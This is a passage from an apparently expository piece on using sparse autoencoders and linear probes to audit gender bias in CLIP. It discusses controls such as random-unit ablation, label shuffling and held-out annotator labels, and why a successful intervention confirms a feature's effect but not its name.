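On FairFace, Select-and-Project lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.048. BendVLM, which doesn't use an autoencoder, lowered it to 0.010. Using both lowered it to 0.008, which is within the margin of error of the result for BendVLM alone. Selecting units whose activity best tracked how closely CLIP matched images to phrases such as "a photo of a male" made the bias worse, raising the divergence to 0.346. The phrases apparently led to the wrong units, so audits that name units from text alone may also misidentify them.

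Each of these FairFace and CelebA results uses labels from the same collection both to select units and to score bias. The researchers used separate images for the two steps, but their tables include no randomly chosen units.

Linear probes are usually better than autoencoders at detecting a known concept. None of the autoencoders that Klotz and colleagues tested matched the labels nearly as well as a probe did, and Mencattini and colleagues found the same for objects. Bărbălau and colleagues cite two comparisons on language models. In one, adding autoencoders to a researcher's other tools gave no consistent advantage. In the other, autoencoders were worse than probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. An auditor who already has gender labels and only wants to know whether CLIP's vectors contain gender information should probably use a probe. An autoencoder is more useful for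 finding cues that nobody thought to label.

### Which control answers which doubt?

Four controls address different ways in which an internal audit can go wrong:

| Control | Doubt it addresses | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate random units from the same layer | Any interference of this size might change the output | The chosen units may have the wrong name |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the selection | One of thousands of units may fit the labels by chance | The real labels may follow a cue such as hair |
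| Name the unit again with labels from another source | The name may depend on one group of annotators | Both sources may share a habit |
| Choose thresholds on images not used for scoring | The threshold may suit only the test images | The same annotators may have labelled both sets |

Comparison with random units showed that the gender result in DeBiasLens was weak, while comparison with random heads supported the finding by Yasser and colleagues. Such a comparison is fair only if the random units are about as active as the chosen ones. Ablating units that rarely respond would change little, so almost any other selection would look better.

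Shuffling labels matters most when there are many units and few images. Suppose an auditor has 500 images labelled female and 500 labelled male, and 6,144 independent units that are each active on half of the images regardless of gender. For a single unit, the difference between the shares of female and male images that activate it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The largest gap in the "female" direction across all the units would be about 12 points by chance. To count as a real "female" unit, a unit has to show a larger gap than the auditor finds by shuffling the labels many times and taking the largest gap each time.

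Held-out labels have to come from different annotators or answer a different question, not just cover different images. For a claim about appearance, labels from annotators in another country would be a good test.

Li's study shows how to keep thresholds separate from the results used to test them. A simple rule predicted from two cosines whether a pair of units would pass, and Li set its cut-offs on a development set-up that played no part in the main results. The rule was wrong for 55 of 2,560 pairs in the development set-up and for 57 to 86 in the three new set-ups. Li could measure this small increase only because the new results had no influence on the cut-offs.

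### What a successful intervention confirms

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept much of this criticism. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the units as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features it uses. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using them to find concepts that researchers did not already have in mind. On this view, a unit suggests a hypothesis to test. If an intervention confirms the hypothesis, it doesn't matter much whether another seed would have divided the activations differently.

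The melanoma study supports this defence. The red-hue unit may not appear in every training run, but the researchers used it to find a weakness in the classifier, which they then confirmed and reduced. Repeatability matters more when an auditor wants to compare two models or report how many "gender units" a model has, because those results could change with the random seed.

Intervening on a feature inside the model can confirm that it affects the model's output, but not that its name is right. In the hair-length example, the misnamed "female" unit would pass such a test. It could also outperform randomly chosen units and reappear in every training run.

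Dreyer and colleagues also had good evidence for the name "red hue", because they could make a photograph redder and measure the effect. The same test for gender would require editing a photograph of a man to make him look like a woman while changing nothing else. Someone would have to decide whether that includes longer hair, so the choice of edits would be open to the same dispute as the labels.
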